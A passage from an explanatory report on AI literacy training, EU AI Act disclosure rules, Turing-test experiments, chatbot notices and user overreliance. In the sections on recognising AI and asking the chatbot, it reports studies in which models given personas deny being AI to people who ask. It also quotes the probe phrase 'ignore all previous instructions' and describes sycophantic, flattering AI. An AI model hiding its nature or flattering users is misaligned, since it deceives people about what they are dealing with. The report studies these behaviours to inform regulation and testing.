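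For chatbots, however, the link between literacy and use is uncertain. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the study in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. Claude and ChatGPT had written that study's 17-question literacy test from Long and Magerko's competencies. For image generators, productivity tools, design services and health apps, the predicted share of people who had never used the tool rose from 50 per cent at very low literacy to 82 per cent at very high literacy. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27 to 35 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. With the control variables that Tully and colleagues had used, the link for writing assistants became significant but was still weaker than for the other tools. Because the result depends so much on the choice of controls, it is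 not a sound basis for predicting who will use a chatbot.

### What people know about AI

Jin and colleagues tested about 200 university students recruited online, and the results for each question roughly show which facts are common knowledge. About 90 per cent knew that generative AI can produce human-like text. About 72 per cent would check the original paper in the screen-time question, and 70 per cent knew to compare a language model's information with other credible sources. Only 60 per cent correctly answered the question about the privacy risk of sending personal information to an AI tool.

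Only 27 per cent of respondents correctly answered that a language model produces text by predicting the next word, barely more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. One of the wrong options was that the model analyses and summarises large volumes of web content. Anyone who believes this has a reason to trust a chatbot's citations, because they will assume the citations come from real pages.

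So more students knew what to do than knew why. But knowing what to do does not guarantee that people will do it. The lawyers in the Lacey case would probably have correctly answered the question about comparing sources, and they still filed the false citations.

Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Tully and colleagues compared AI talent with attitudes to AI in 27 countries. They measured talent with an index by the media company Tortoise, which draws on AI job titles, programming activity and coursework. For attitudes, they used an Ipsos survey that asked adults, among other things, whether they expected AI products to make life easier. People in countries with more AI talent were less receptive to AI on average. But the number of specialists in a country is weak evidence of what an ordinary resident knows, and wealth or education could still explain some of the pattern,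 although the link remained after adjustment for both.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) plans to fill part of this gap by including media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its international assessment of 15-year-olds. Students will use simulated versions of the web, social media and generative AI tools. Scoring what students do should avoid the main fault of self-ratings, but the results will not cover adults, who make most of the decisions at work.

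### Building a training programme

An employer can test its own staff on its own tools without waiting for better surveys. It should begin by listing roles, since people in different roles need different habits. In a law firm, one person may prompt the AI, another may build on the draft and a third may sign the brief. The first needs to label AI text before passing it on, which the Ellis George lawyer did not do. The second needs to ask where the draft came from. The third needs to check the citations wherever the draft came from. The list should also include managers, because they set the deadlines and need to allow time for checking.

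The firm should next use its logs, complaints and near misses to choose which errors to teach. The best candidates do serious harm and regularly get past staff, even if they are rare. A citation to a nonexistent case is serious but easy to catch by looking it up. A real case that the AI has misdescribed is harder to catch, because the case will appear in a database search and staff have to read the decision to find the mistake. Staff should also learn what to conclude from an error. For example, one false citation is a reason to check them all, which K&L Gates seems not to have done when it corrected its brief.

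Trainees should then practise on real outputs from the tool they use, under realistic time pressure, and find out straight away what they missed. A short explanation of how the tool works is useful, but a long one may not be. Long and Magerko cite research in which showing people too much of a system's inner workings overwhelmed them, while showing too little held back learning. They also recommend teaching about bias with messy data that matter personally to the learners. For recruiters, that could be the company's own past hiring records, with the names removed.

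Trainers could ask trainees to estimate their score before they see it. Most will probably guess too high, and the surprise may reduce overconfidence more than a lecture would. The exercise is easy to try but unproven. Fernandes and colleagues' participants overestimated themselves even when they expected money for accuracy, but they did not get feedback and a second attempt. Trainees need separate exercises to practise resisting a manipulative chatbot or recognising an AI-written phishing message.

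To find out whether the training works, the firm should test behaviour before and after it. Staff review a batch of outputs, some with planted errors and some without. The firm needs two batches of similar difficulty, with half the staff starting on each, so that nobody sees the same error twice and an easier batch cannot pass for progress. It also needs a comparison group that takes both tests but has the training later. Suppose the results look like this (the figures are invented):

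| Invented result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trained group: planted errors noticed | 40% | 60% |
| Waiting group: planted errors noticed | 40% | 50% |
| Trained group: sound outputs wrongly flagged | 10% | 30% |
| Waiting group: sound outputs wrongly flagged | 10% | 10% |

The trained group improved by 20 percentage points, but the waiting group improved by 10 just from taking the test twice, so the training itself added about 10 points. In the hypothetical service of 100,000 answers, raising the rate at which users notice from 40 to 50 per cent would prevent 135 of the 1,260 remaining harms.

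The training also made people suspicious of good answers. If 20 of every 1,000 outputs are harmful, as in that service, noticing an extra 10 per cent of them catches two more errors. Wrongly flagging an extra 20 per cent of the 980 sound outputs leads to 196 needless checks, or 98 for each additional error caught. At five minutes a check, that is more than eight hours per error. This may be worthwhile for a false citation in a court filing, but it clearly isn't for a clumsy sentence in an internal memo. A firm that planted errors in every test item would not detect these false alarms, because the test would contain no sound outputs.

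The last step is to repeat the test a few months later with new material, preferably mixed into ordinary work so that staff do not know which items are tests. If the trained group's rate of noticing errors has fallen from 60 to 52 per cent while the waiting group's is still 50, the benefit has almost gone and the firm needs refresher sessions or a different kind of safeguard. This comparison only works if the waiting group is still untrained, and the delay is harmful if those staff miss serious errors in the meantime. The firm should also retest when the provider changes the model, since the new one may make different mistakes. Interviews with trainees, which NEC used to evaluate its trial of the Risk Chain Model, would probably not reveal that the benefit had faded or that staff were missing the new model's mistakes.

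MAILS and similar questionnaires are a bad choice for measuring the effect of a course. People may rate themselves higher afterward because they enjoyed it, or lower because they learned how much they did not know.

### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

The original Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which applied from February 2025, required providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others operating or using AI on their behalf. These measures had to take into account what those people already knew, where they would use the system, and on whom they would use it. The Act did not define a sufficient level or prescribe a test.

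In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this duty from companies as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission and the member states would instead have encouraged providers and deployers to take literacy measures. Training would have become voluntary under Article 4, although other parts of the Act could still have required it.

The final law kept a duty on companies but weakened it. Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers have had to take measures that support AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that each individual reaches a sufficient level. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises that in practice this means documenting training and awareness programmes, but not certifying anyone's competence. *EU AI Act* (2026), a notice from the German learning platform AI Campus, adds that the Commission and member states are to help organisations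 comply, partly with practical examples. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, is to develop recommendations and common objectives. It can draw on existing frameworks such as DigComp, the EU's description of the digital skills people need.

Users probably lose little from dropping the individual guarantee. The original duty already required only best efforts, and a test with GLAT's reliability could not have shown with confidence that a particular employee was above a threshold. A bigger weakness is that a company can apparently comply by keeping records of a course that changed nobody's behaviour. An attendance list doesn't show how many errors staff notice, so anyone judging a service should ask for test results from before and after the training.

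The Act sets a stricter rule for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment. Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight of such a system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the 2026 changes postponed these obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a company that screens job applicants with AI has only the softer duty in Article 4 regarding its recruiters' AI literacy.

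Article 4 covers employees and others who operate AI for the organisation, such as contractors and agency workers. It does not cover customers, or affected persons such as rejected job applicants. The bank in the loan case would have to support the literacy of its loan officers, but not of its loan applicants. The smart-home manufacturer would have to train its engineers and support staff, but not the resident.

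Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters for an employer is covered by the employer's duty under Article 4. If they ask the same chatbot at home whether two medicines are safe to take together, nobody has a duty under Article 4 to have taught them anything, although a mistake about medicines could hurt them far more than a mistake in a letter.

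## Telling people that they are dealing with AI

People can fail to notice AI in different situations. A customer chatting with "Emma from support" may not know that Emma is a chatbot. Wilner did not know that AI had written parts of the Lacey brief. The applicant in the hiring case may never learn that AI scored the application.

The available clues also differ from case to case. The customer can question Emma, and a reader can look for signs of AI in a text, though usually without much success. A rejection letter reads the same whether or not AI scored the application, so the applicant will know only if the company tells them.

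### Recognising an AI in conversation

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports 1,023 games of the test, played by 126 students and 158 online workers. The judge wrote to both parties on a split screen for up to five minutes and knew that exactly one was an AI, so guessing at random would be right half the time.

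| AI system | Its instructions | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | The same | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Convince the judge that you are human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Convince the judge that you are human | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | Fixed rules | 23% |
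| GPT-4o | Convince the judge that you are human | 21% |

Judges still struggled to identify the AI when they had more time. In a repeat of the experiment with 15-minute conversations, they mistook GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of games and Llama in 56 per cent, when both models played the same character. They did recognise ELIZA as a machine, so they were not simply guessing.

Outside the laboratory, people are probably worse at recognizing AI, because they have no real person to compare it with and often no reason to suspect anything. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human.

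Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted how accurately judges could tell an AI from a human. The online workers' estimates of their own accuracy did not predict their actual accuracy either, which is another reason to distrust the MAILS statement about telling an AI from a "real human".

A test with spoken conversation gave a different result. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), the people most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time and the least familiar 64.2 per cent. None of the speech systems in that test passed as human, so perhaps experience helps people notice flaws while there are still flaws to notice. Listeners also made the opposite mistake. They judged real people to be human 87 per cent of the time in English and only 70 per cent in Chinese. (Cloned voices of people the listener knows are a separate problem, which belongs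 with fraud.)

Some ways of checking whether one is talking to an AI seem to work better than others. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk, and asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". But few judges did this, and those who did may already have been more skilled. An operator who wanted to deceive people could also prepare the model for such tricks once they became well known.

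Group conversation may make AI easier to recognise. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), several people and AIs talked together, and the people told humans from AIs with 72.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 46.9 per cent for AI judges. On average, the AIs wrote much longer messages than the people. Their short messages often looked human, so an operator could probably remove much of this clue by limiting message length.

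These results seem to conflict with an experiment in which almost everyone recognised the AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Even in the group that saw no label, 98 to 99 per cent said afterwards that they had talked with an AI. The researchers suggest that participants recognised the AI by its polished, fact-filled replies.

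The difference probably depends on what the operator wants. An ordinary chatbot does little to seem human and most people recognise it, but a few lines of instructions can make the same kind of model hard to detect. This limits the value of labels, because honest providers will often be labelling chatbots that people already recognise, while dishonest providers will leave the label off.

### Asking the chatbot

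In Jones and Bergen's games, where the AI had instructions to lie, judges directly asked the other party whether it was human 19 per cent of the time. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested how models answer under more ordinary instructions. They put 20 versions of the question, including "Are you a human?", to six models and varied each model's instructions. They counted an answer as disclosure only if the model plainly identified itself as AI, so a reply such as "That's kinda deep for me" did not count.

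Most models almost always disclosed that they were AI when their only role was a helpful assistant. When the instructions gave them a character, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, the rate fell below 50 per cent for most of them, even though nobody had asked them to lie. When the instructions explicitly told them not to admit being AI, every model's rate in text was below 1.5 per cent. Under hostile instructions, the rate stayed below 25 per cent even with an added line telling the model always to disclose when asked.

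The tests used single questions in English, and some of the models are no longer current. They still show why a provider should ask its finished service, in its usual persona, whether it is an AI, rather than rely on how the underlying model behaves. If the service fails, Gausen and colleagues recommend training the model to disclose that it is an AI or adding a filter that recognises the question and ensures an honest answer.

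They would let the chatbot stay in character the rest of the time. A companion chatbot could answer "Are you my girlfriend?" in character, because the question is about a role, but it would always answer "Are you a human?" truthfully. They considered a standard safe phrase such as "AI alert" but decided against it, partly because it would protect only people who knew it and attackers would know exactly which input to train against.

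Of course, this helps only people who think to ask.

### Recognising AI text

Readers usually cannot find out whether AI wrote a text by questioning it. Gausen and colleagues cite research in which experienced academic reviewers struggled to distinguish abstracts written by ChatGPT from those written by people.

Statistical analysis can detect AI-generated text better than readers do. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication*, compared social media text by people with text from nine open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They could distinguish even the output of the models they had tuned most closely to human writing, but this does not mean that someone scrolling through a feed can do the same.

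*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that vendors of AI-detection tools advertise accuracy of up to 99.6 per cent, mostly without verification, and that OpenAI has withdrawn detectors of its own as problems with accuracy persisted. The paper cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers reported using such tools regularly.

Even a fairly accurate AI detector can lead to many false accusations. In an invented example, a school checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. The detector flags 95 per cent of the AI essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. That gives 95 correct flags and 45 false ones, so nearly a third of the accused students wrote their own essays. If the errors fall mostly on people with an unusual style, those people are wrongly flagged more often than the 5 per cent average suggests. A school should not punish a student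 because of a flag alone.

A more promising approach is to mark the text when the AI generates it, for example with a watermark, which is a hidden pattern that software can detect. Readers then need a platform to check for the mark and show them the result, or they need to know that a checking tool exists and how to interpret its results.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets the article. National authorities will probably use them as a starting point, although the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively.

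The Act deals with the three kinds of ignorance in separate rules:

| What the person may not know | Rule | Who must act | Who may still not find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other party is AI | Article 50(1): inform people who interact directly with an AI system | Provider | People dealing with a system whose nature the provider considers obvious |
| AI made a text | Article 50(2): mark output so that software can detect it | Provider | Readers without a detection tool |
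| AI made a text | Article 50(4): label published text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Readers of private correspondence, or of text under human review and editorial responsibility |
| AI shaped a decision about them | Article 26(11): inform people that they are subject to a high-risk system | Deployer | People affected by systems outside the high-risk category |

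Article 50 also requires deployers to label deepfakes and to tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Small firms face the lower of the two limits. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the supervising authority.

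A chatbot's provider must build in a notice that users are dealing with AI, wherever the provider has its headquarters. A shop that offers an unmodified chatbot under the supplier's name can leave this duty to the supplier. A shop that modifies an existing system and launches it under its own name becomes a provider, and so does a company that builds a chatbot for its own use.

People must be told by the start of their first interaction that they are dealing with AI, and the European Commission expects at least one notice at the start of each session. If a daughter takes over her father's call to an AI helpline, that is her first interaction, even if he has already heard the notice.

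Article 50(1) covers only direct interaction with AI. If a support worker properly reviews an AI draft and sends it, the customer is dealing with the worker, so no notice is required. Notice is still required if staff could have stepped in but didn't. Spam filters and translation tools fall outside the rule. So do systems that only advise staff, which is why the rule doesn't help the job applicant.

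**The exception for obvious AI.** A provider need not tell people that they are dealing with AI when this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". EU consumer law uses this phrase to describe the average consumer. The provider must first work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people it did not have in mind, and then ask what an average member of that group would notice.

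The Commission reads the exception as applying only when "almost no doubt" remains that people are dealing with AI. A coding assistant open only to professional developers qualifies, and so does a computer-controlled character in a game that clearly has no other human players. A help-desk chatbot does not qualify, and neither does a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal.

On the Commission's reading, the provider of a service open to the general public cannot rely on Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result to argue that nearly everyone recognises a chatbot, because the service's audience includes children, older people and people with cognitive disabilities. This seems right, since an opening notice takes very little effort and the few people who need it may be the least able to protect themselves. An online survey is also a poor way to count these people.

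An AI agent carries out tasks for someone, such as booking a hotel or negotiating a price. The Commission expects an agent to disclose to the people it deals with that it is AI and whom it is acting for. Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will contact, so they should design it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. At key steps, such as authorising a purchase, the agent should also identify itself to the user who gave it the task.

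The requirement to label published text has a wide exception. No label is needed if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must deal with the substance and include at least a fact check, so correcting the grammar is not enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

Professional correspondence needs no visible label. If the Lacey case had happened in Europe, the Ellis George lawyer could have emailed the same outline to K&L Gates without breaching Article 50(4). A law firm that wants to prevent this has to make its own rule. Article 50(2) requires marks that software can detect, and since 2 December 2026 this has applied to older systems too, but K&L Gates would have had to check the outline for them.

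**Decisions.** Article 26(11) is the rule that could help the job applicant. Like the other high-risk obligations, it will not apply to stand-alone systems until December 2027. A company can combine the notice it requires with the one for a chatbot, for example when a chatbot collects the application and another system scores it, but the combined notice must state both facts.

### Writing the notice

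The simplest wording is usually best. The Commission gives the example "You are interacting with an AI system". It rejects vague words such as "assistant", general statements that a website uses AI, and technical descriptions such as "this system uses LLMs" that leave the user to work out what is replying. It also rejects notices that appear only in the terms and conditions.

These invented notices show the difference:

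| Situation | Too weak | Clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's website chat | Hi, I'm Emma, your assistant. | Hi, I'm Emma, an AI system. I'm not a person. |
| Clinic's telephone line | A short tone before the greeting | You're speaking to an AI system, not to a member of staff. |
| Agent writing to a hotel | I'm writing for a customer. | I'm an AI agent making a booking for Ana Silva. |
| Letter to a job applicant | We use modern technology in recruitment. | An AI system scored your application. A recruiter read it and made the decision. |

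The last notice must be true. If the recruiter saw only the score, the letter should say that instead.

On a screen, the notice should appear before or with the first message and near the box where people type. In January 2026, Gausen and colleagues found that Claude and the companion service Character.AI showed their notices in small type. They suggest this may be a deliberate compromise that satisfies the rules without disturbing users who want to stay immersed.

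A caller has no screen to look back at, so the clinic must speak its notice at the start of the call. The Commission accepts a tone only as an addition to the spoken notice, for instance for people with impaired sight. It also suggests repeating the notice in long calls, especially after an interruption or when the AI changes role. A good time to repeat it would be when a clinic's system finishes booking an appointment and begins asking about symptoms.

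People stop noticing a message they see constantly. The Commission considers a single prominent notice sufficient in most cases but expects reminders in riskier cases, such as health or financial advice, services for vulnerable people and emotional relationships with a chatbot. If children may use the service, the notice must be in language they understand.

### Testing whether people understood

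A notice can comply with every rule and still leave people with the wrong idea. Suppose a company has 200 customers use its service with the notice in place, then asks them who or what wrote the replies. The options are a person, an AI, a person using AI, and "I don't know". All figures in this example are invented. If 170 choose correctly, the estimate is 170/200, or 85 per cent. The usual 95 per cent interval is:

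*0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.85 ± 0.05*

The true share could therefore plausibly be from about 80 to 90 per cent. If the service has 100,000 users like those in the test, between 10,000 and 20,000 of them would not know what they were dealing with. Halving the interval would take about 800 participants.

A company should not ask people whether they remember seeing an AI label. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5 per cent of the people who were shown no label said they remembered seeing one.

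It also needs a group that uses the service without the notice. If 160 of 200 people in that group answer correctly, the notice seems to have added 5 percentage points, but the interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the company would have shown that most people understand, but not that the notice is the reason. Some test chats should have a real person replying, because otherwise a participant who always answers "AI" would get a perfect score.

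An overall average can also hide poor results in one group. Suppose that 40 of the 200 people who saw the notice are over 70, and that 26 of them (65 per cent) answer correctly, compared with 144 of the 160 younger people (90 per cent). With only 40 people in the older group, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50 to 80 per cent, but even 80 per cent would be a reason to rewrite the notice and test it on more older people.

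To check that applicants understand a decision notice, the company should ask them what part the AI played and whether a person could change the result. An applicant who remembers the word "AI" but thinks it only sorted the mail has not understood the notice.

### What disclosure changes

Experiments so far give little support to the Commission's hope that knowing about the AI will help people avoid overreliance and adjust their trust.

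Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured people's support for a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label that stayed on the screen. In their main statistical model, the difference was 0.06 points, with a plausible range of about −2 to 2. Nor did the label make people feel colder towards the chatbot or more likely to see it as manipulative. They had noticed it, since 97.8 per cent of those who saw it recalled it. (Telling people what the chatbot was trying to achieve did reduce its influence, but that is a different kind of warning.)

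The label told most of these people something they already knew, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a label corrects a mistaken belief. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two earlier studies that come closer to testing this. In one, labelling written arguments as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In the other, conversations changed people's minds about equally whether they believed they were talking with an AI or a human. Telling people that they are dealing with a persuasive AI may therefore do little to protect them, even if they didn't already know.

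Results are similar for advice on personal matters. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. A basic AI label made no detectable difference. Two stronger warnings, one about the sycophancy and one about its impact, reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less keen to return, but had little effect on whether the advice swayed them. Measuring only trust would have made the stronger warnings look more useful than they were.

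An assessor estimating residual risk should therefore not assume that an AI label helps users notice harmful answers. The label may still prompt people to ask for a human and give them grounds to complain if the service lied, but none of these experiments measured those effects.

A notice that people are dealing with AI could increase or reduce the private information they share. Gausen and colleagues worry that people who mistake an AI for a person will share sensitive information inappropriately. But some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and will not judge or gossip, so a notice might lead them to share more. A service that handles health or money should measure what people reveal with and without the notice, and should tell them separately where the information goes.

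Disclosure can also reduce the comfort people get from AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) cites research in which AI made people feel heard, but an AI label weakened the effect. This is a real loss for someone who needed comfort, and it gives providers a commercial motive to keep the notice small. But it is a poor reason to hide the AI, because the person's comfort would depend on a false belief, and they might make decisions based on that belief.

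### Reminders from companion chatbots

People who use companion chatbots usually know that the companion is a machine. Laws in New York and California nevertheless require the chatbot to remind users regularly, and the Commission considers such reminders likely to be necessary where users may form emotional attachments. The idea is that users who remember that the companion has no human feelings will become less attached and less dependent.

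Dependence on AI companions is a reasonable concern. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with few social ties who turned to AI companions for emotional support. People who already feel worse may be more likely to seek that support, so this alone does not show that the companions caused the lower well-being. It also does not show whether reminding users that they are talking to an AI would help.

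Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, think reminding people that they are talking to a chatbot could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the opinion paper they published in February 2026. They point to several studies in which people formed strong attachments to AI companions while fully aware that these were not human. If people confide more because they are talking to a machine, and confiding builds closeness, a reminder might strengthen the attachment.

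Their more serious concern is that a reminder may distress a lonely person by repeating that the one source of support they feel they have is not a person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, because the user may want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. They mention a young person whose final message expressed this wish.

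That message does not show that a reminder caused the death, and the paper makes an argument rather than reporting a trial. The studies of attachment are stronger evidence, but only that knowing they are talking to an AI is not enough to keep people from becoming attached. Nobody seems to have shown either that regular reminders protect lonely users or that they commonly hurt them. In Michigan State University's (2026) report on the paper, the two researchers call for studies of how reminders affect dependence and how best to phrase them.

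Providers have to choose before those studies exist. The objection is much weaker against a clear notice at the start and an honest answer whenever the user asks, so a companion should have both. Where the law also requires reminders, the provider may have some choice over their wording and exact timing. A reminder between topics is probably safer than one that interrupts a user who is admitting to being lonely. Saying "I'm an AI" is also gentler than listing the feelings the companion cannot have.

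The provider could test these choices by randomly assigning consenting adults to different wordings and timings that the law allows, then measuring their loneliness, distress and contact with other people over several months. It should exclude people at immediate risk and stop early if one version appears harmful. The provider would learn almost nothing from counting how many users click "I understand", since these users already knew they were talking to an AI.

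Reminders should not replace work on how the companion responds in a crisis. The editorial *When Compliance Is Not Safety* describes a hypothetical distressed adolescent who turns to a companion late at night because it seems more available than a parent or clinician. It argues that the teenager's safety then depends on the chatbot's responses and omissions, whatever notices the company has displayed. An assessor should therefore test that conversation on the real service, including a long version in which the distress emerges slowly, and read the replies.

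## Helping users judge when to rely on an answer

Someone who knows that a chatbot wrote an answer still has to decide whether to act on it. They can accept a wrong answer (overreliance) or reject a correct one (underreliance). In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) describe reliance as appropriate when a person accepts the AI's correct answers and corrects its wrong ones.

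Overreliance is the more frequent error in experiments, but underreliance does harm too, as when recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study overturned more good recommendations than bad ones. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites research in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it fail, even though it outperformed the human alternative. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews research in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. Simply telling users to be more sceptical could therefore leave some of them worse off.

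### Measuring reliance

How much people say they trust an AI often differs from how much they rely on it, so measuring reliance by asking about trust can be misleading. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study in which radiologists thought less of the same advice when it was labelled as AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants often recognised how good or bad an adviser was but did not adjust how much they relied on it.

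Behavioural measures avoid this problem. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common ones. The switch fraction is how often people replace their initial answer with the AI's. Weight of advice is how far people move a numerical estimate towards the AI's. If a user guesses that a repair will cost £100, the AI's estimate is £200 and the user settles on £150, the weight is 0.5. Neither measure shows whether the user should have moved towards the AI's answer.

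Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that do, which *Explain To Decide* (2023) explains and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out as formulas. They use only cases in which the user and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right:

*relative self-reliance = cases where the user kept a correct answer ÷ cases where the user was right and the AI wrong*

*relative AI reliance = cases where the user switched to a correct answer ÷ cases where the user was wrong and the AI right*

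Suppose that in 40 cases users were right and the AI was wrong, and that users kept their own answer in 22 of them. Their relative self-reliance is 22/40, or 55 per cent. In another 100 cases, users were wrong and the AI was right, and they switched to the AI's answer in 70, so their relative AI reliance is 70 per cent. They gave up 18 correct answers and missed 30 chances to correct a mistake.

These users could tell good advice from bad to some extent, because they switched to the AI's answer 70 per cent of the time when it was right and only 45 per cent of the time when it was wrong. They therefore scored 70 per cent on relative AI reliance and 55 per cent on relative self-reliance, a total of 125. People who switch without being able to tell good advice from bad would total about 100. A user who always defers to the AI scores 100 per cent on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance,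 so an assessor who looked only at the first measure could mistake deference for good judgment.

The 55 per cent figure is also based on only 40 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 70 per cent. This problem gets worse as AI systems improve, because there are fewer natural cases in which the user is right and the AI is wrong, so testers will usually have to plant errors.

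The measures also leave out cases in which the user and the AI make the same mistake, which can be the most dangerous because nothing prompts the user to look again. They require testers to record the user's own answer before showing the AI's, but people don't usually write down an answer before asking a chatbot, and doing so may make them think harder. Testers should therefore show a second group the AI's answer straight away and compare how many planted errors each group accepts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds little research on whether they are valid across different fields.

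### Why fluent answers mislead

People often judge a speaker partly by how well they speak, and a chatbot can be fluent about something false. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested how much this matters with 477 people who thought they were trying a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received false information. The assistant was highly conversational for some people and much less so for others.

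People found the false information more credible when it came from the conversational version. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, and Liao says in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) that people trusted even this more when it came from a very conversational AI.

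The experiment also compared giving people no prompt to check the answer, a small warning icon, a button they could click to verify the answer, and a button they had to click before going on. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it.

This is encouraging, but the people who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so the button may not explain all of their scepticism. Every answer in the experiment was false, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have done very well, and the experiment could not show whether people who checked a true answer would still believe it.

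Yazan (2026) also found that people were more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers when its style was warm. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots rather than on the answer itself. Some checked everything, and others trusted the chatbot by default. If this is generally true, a verification button will mostly attract people who would have checked anyway, and providers should look separately at what everyone else does.

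### Different models, different habits

Even a sensible habit can fail when the model changes. One important difference between models is whether they admit that they don't know something or guess.

In a made-up example, two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 20, the first model guesses on 12 and the second on one, and every guess is wrong. About 13 per cent of the first model's answers are therefore wrong, compared with about 1 per cent of the second's.

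Someone who has used the cautious model for a year has good reason to think that when it answers, it is probably right. If they trust the other model's answers as readily, they will accept many more false ones. Someone switching in the other direction may waste time checking almost everything. A provider can cause the same problem by changing the model behind a familiar chat window, so it should tell users when the new model guesses more often, preferably with an example of the kind of question it gets wrong.

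### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice about effort. People weigh the work of checking the AI's answer or doing the task themselves against the risk of accepting a wrong answer.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an answer has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, checking catches every error, and users make no mistakes when they do the task themselves. A small error takes an hour to fix and a serious one takes ten hours. Users who accept answers unchecked then lose an average of 3 minutes per answer (5 per cent of an hour) if errors are small, and 30 minutes if they are serious.

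| Invented case | Accept unchecked | Check | Do the task oneself | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small error, slow check | 3 min | 10 min | 12 min | Accept |
| Small error, quick check | 3 min | 1 min | 12 min | Check |
| Serious error, slow check | 30 min | 10 min | 12 min | Check, but only just |
| Serious error, very slow check | 30 min | 15 min | 12 min | Do the task oneself |

Checking an answer has to take less time than doing the task without the AI. Otherwise, a careful user has no reason to ask the AI, and a hurried user will accept the answer unchecked. Even a sensible user will skip a check that takes more time than avoiding the likely error is worth.

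Users also have less reason to check an AI's answer when someone else bears the loss from a mistake. A recruiter who wrongly rejects a good applicant may never hear of it, so accepting the AI's verdict carries almost no risk for the recruiter. Making the check easier may not be enough in such cases, so the company has to make it compulsory or take the decision away from the AI.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance because checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to follow worked better, and a larger reward for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

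A maze is a favourable case because anyone can check a route by following it. A patient who reads why a chatbot recommends one medicine over another usually has no similar way to check the explanation. But the studies help explain why popular methods for helping users judge when to rely on an answer work in one setting and fail in another.

### Explanations and confidence displays

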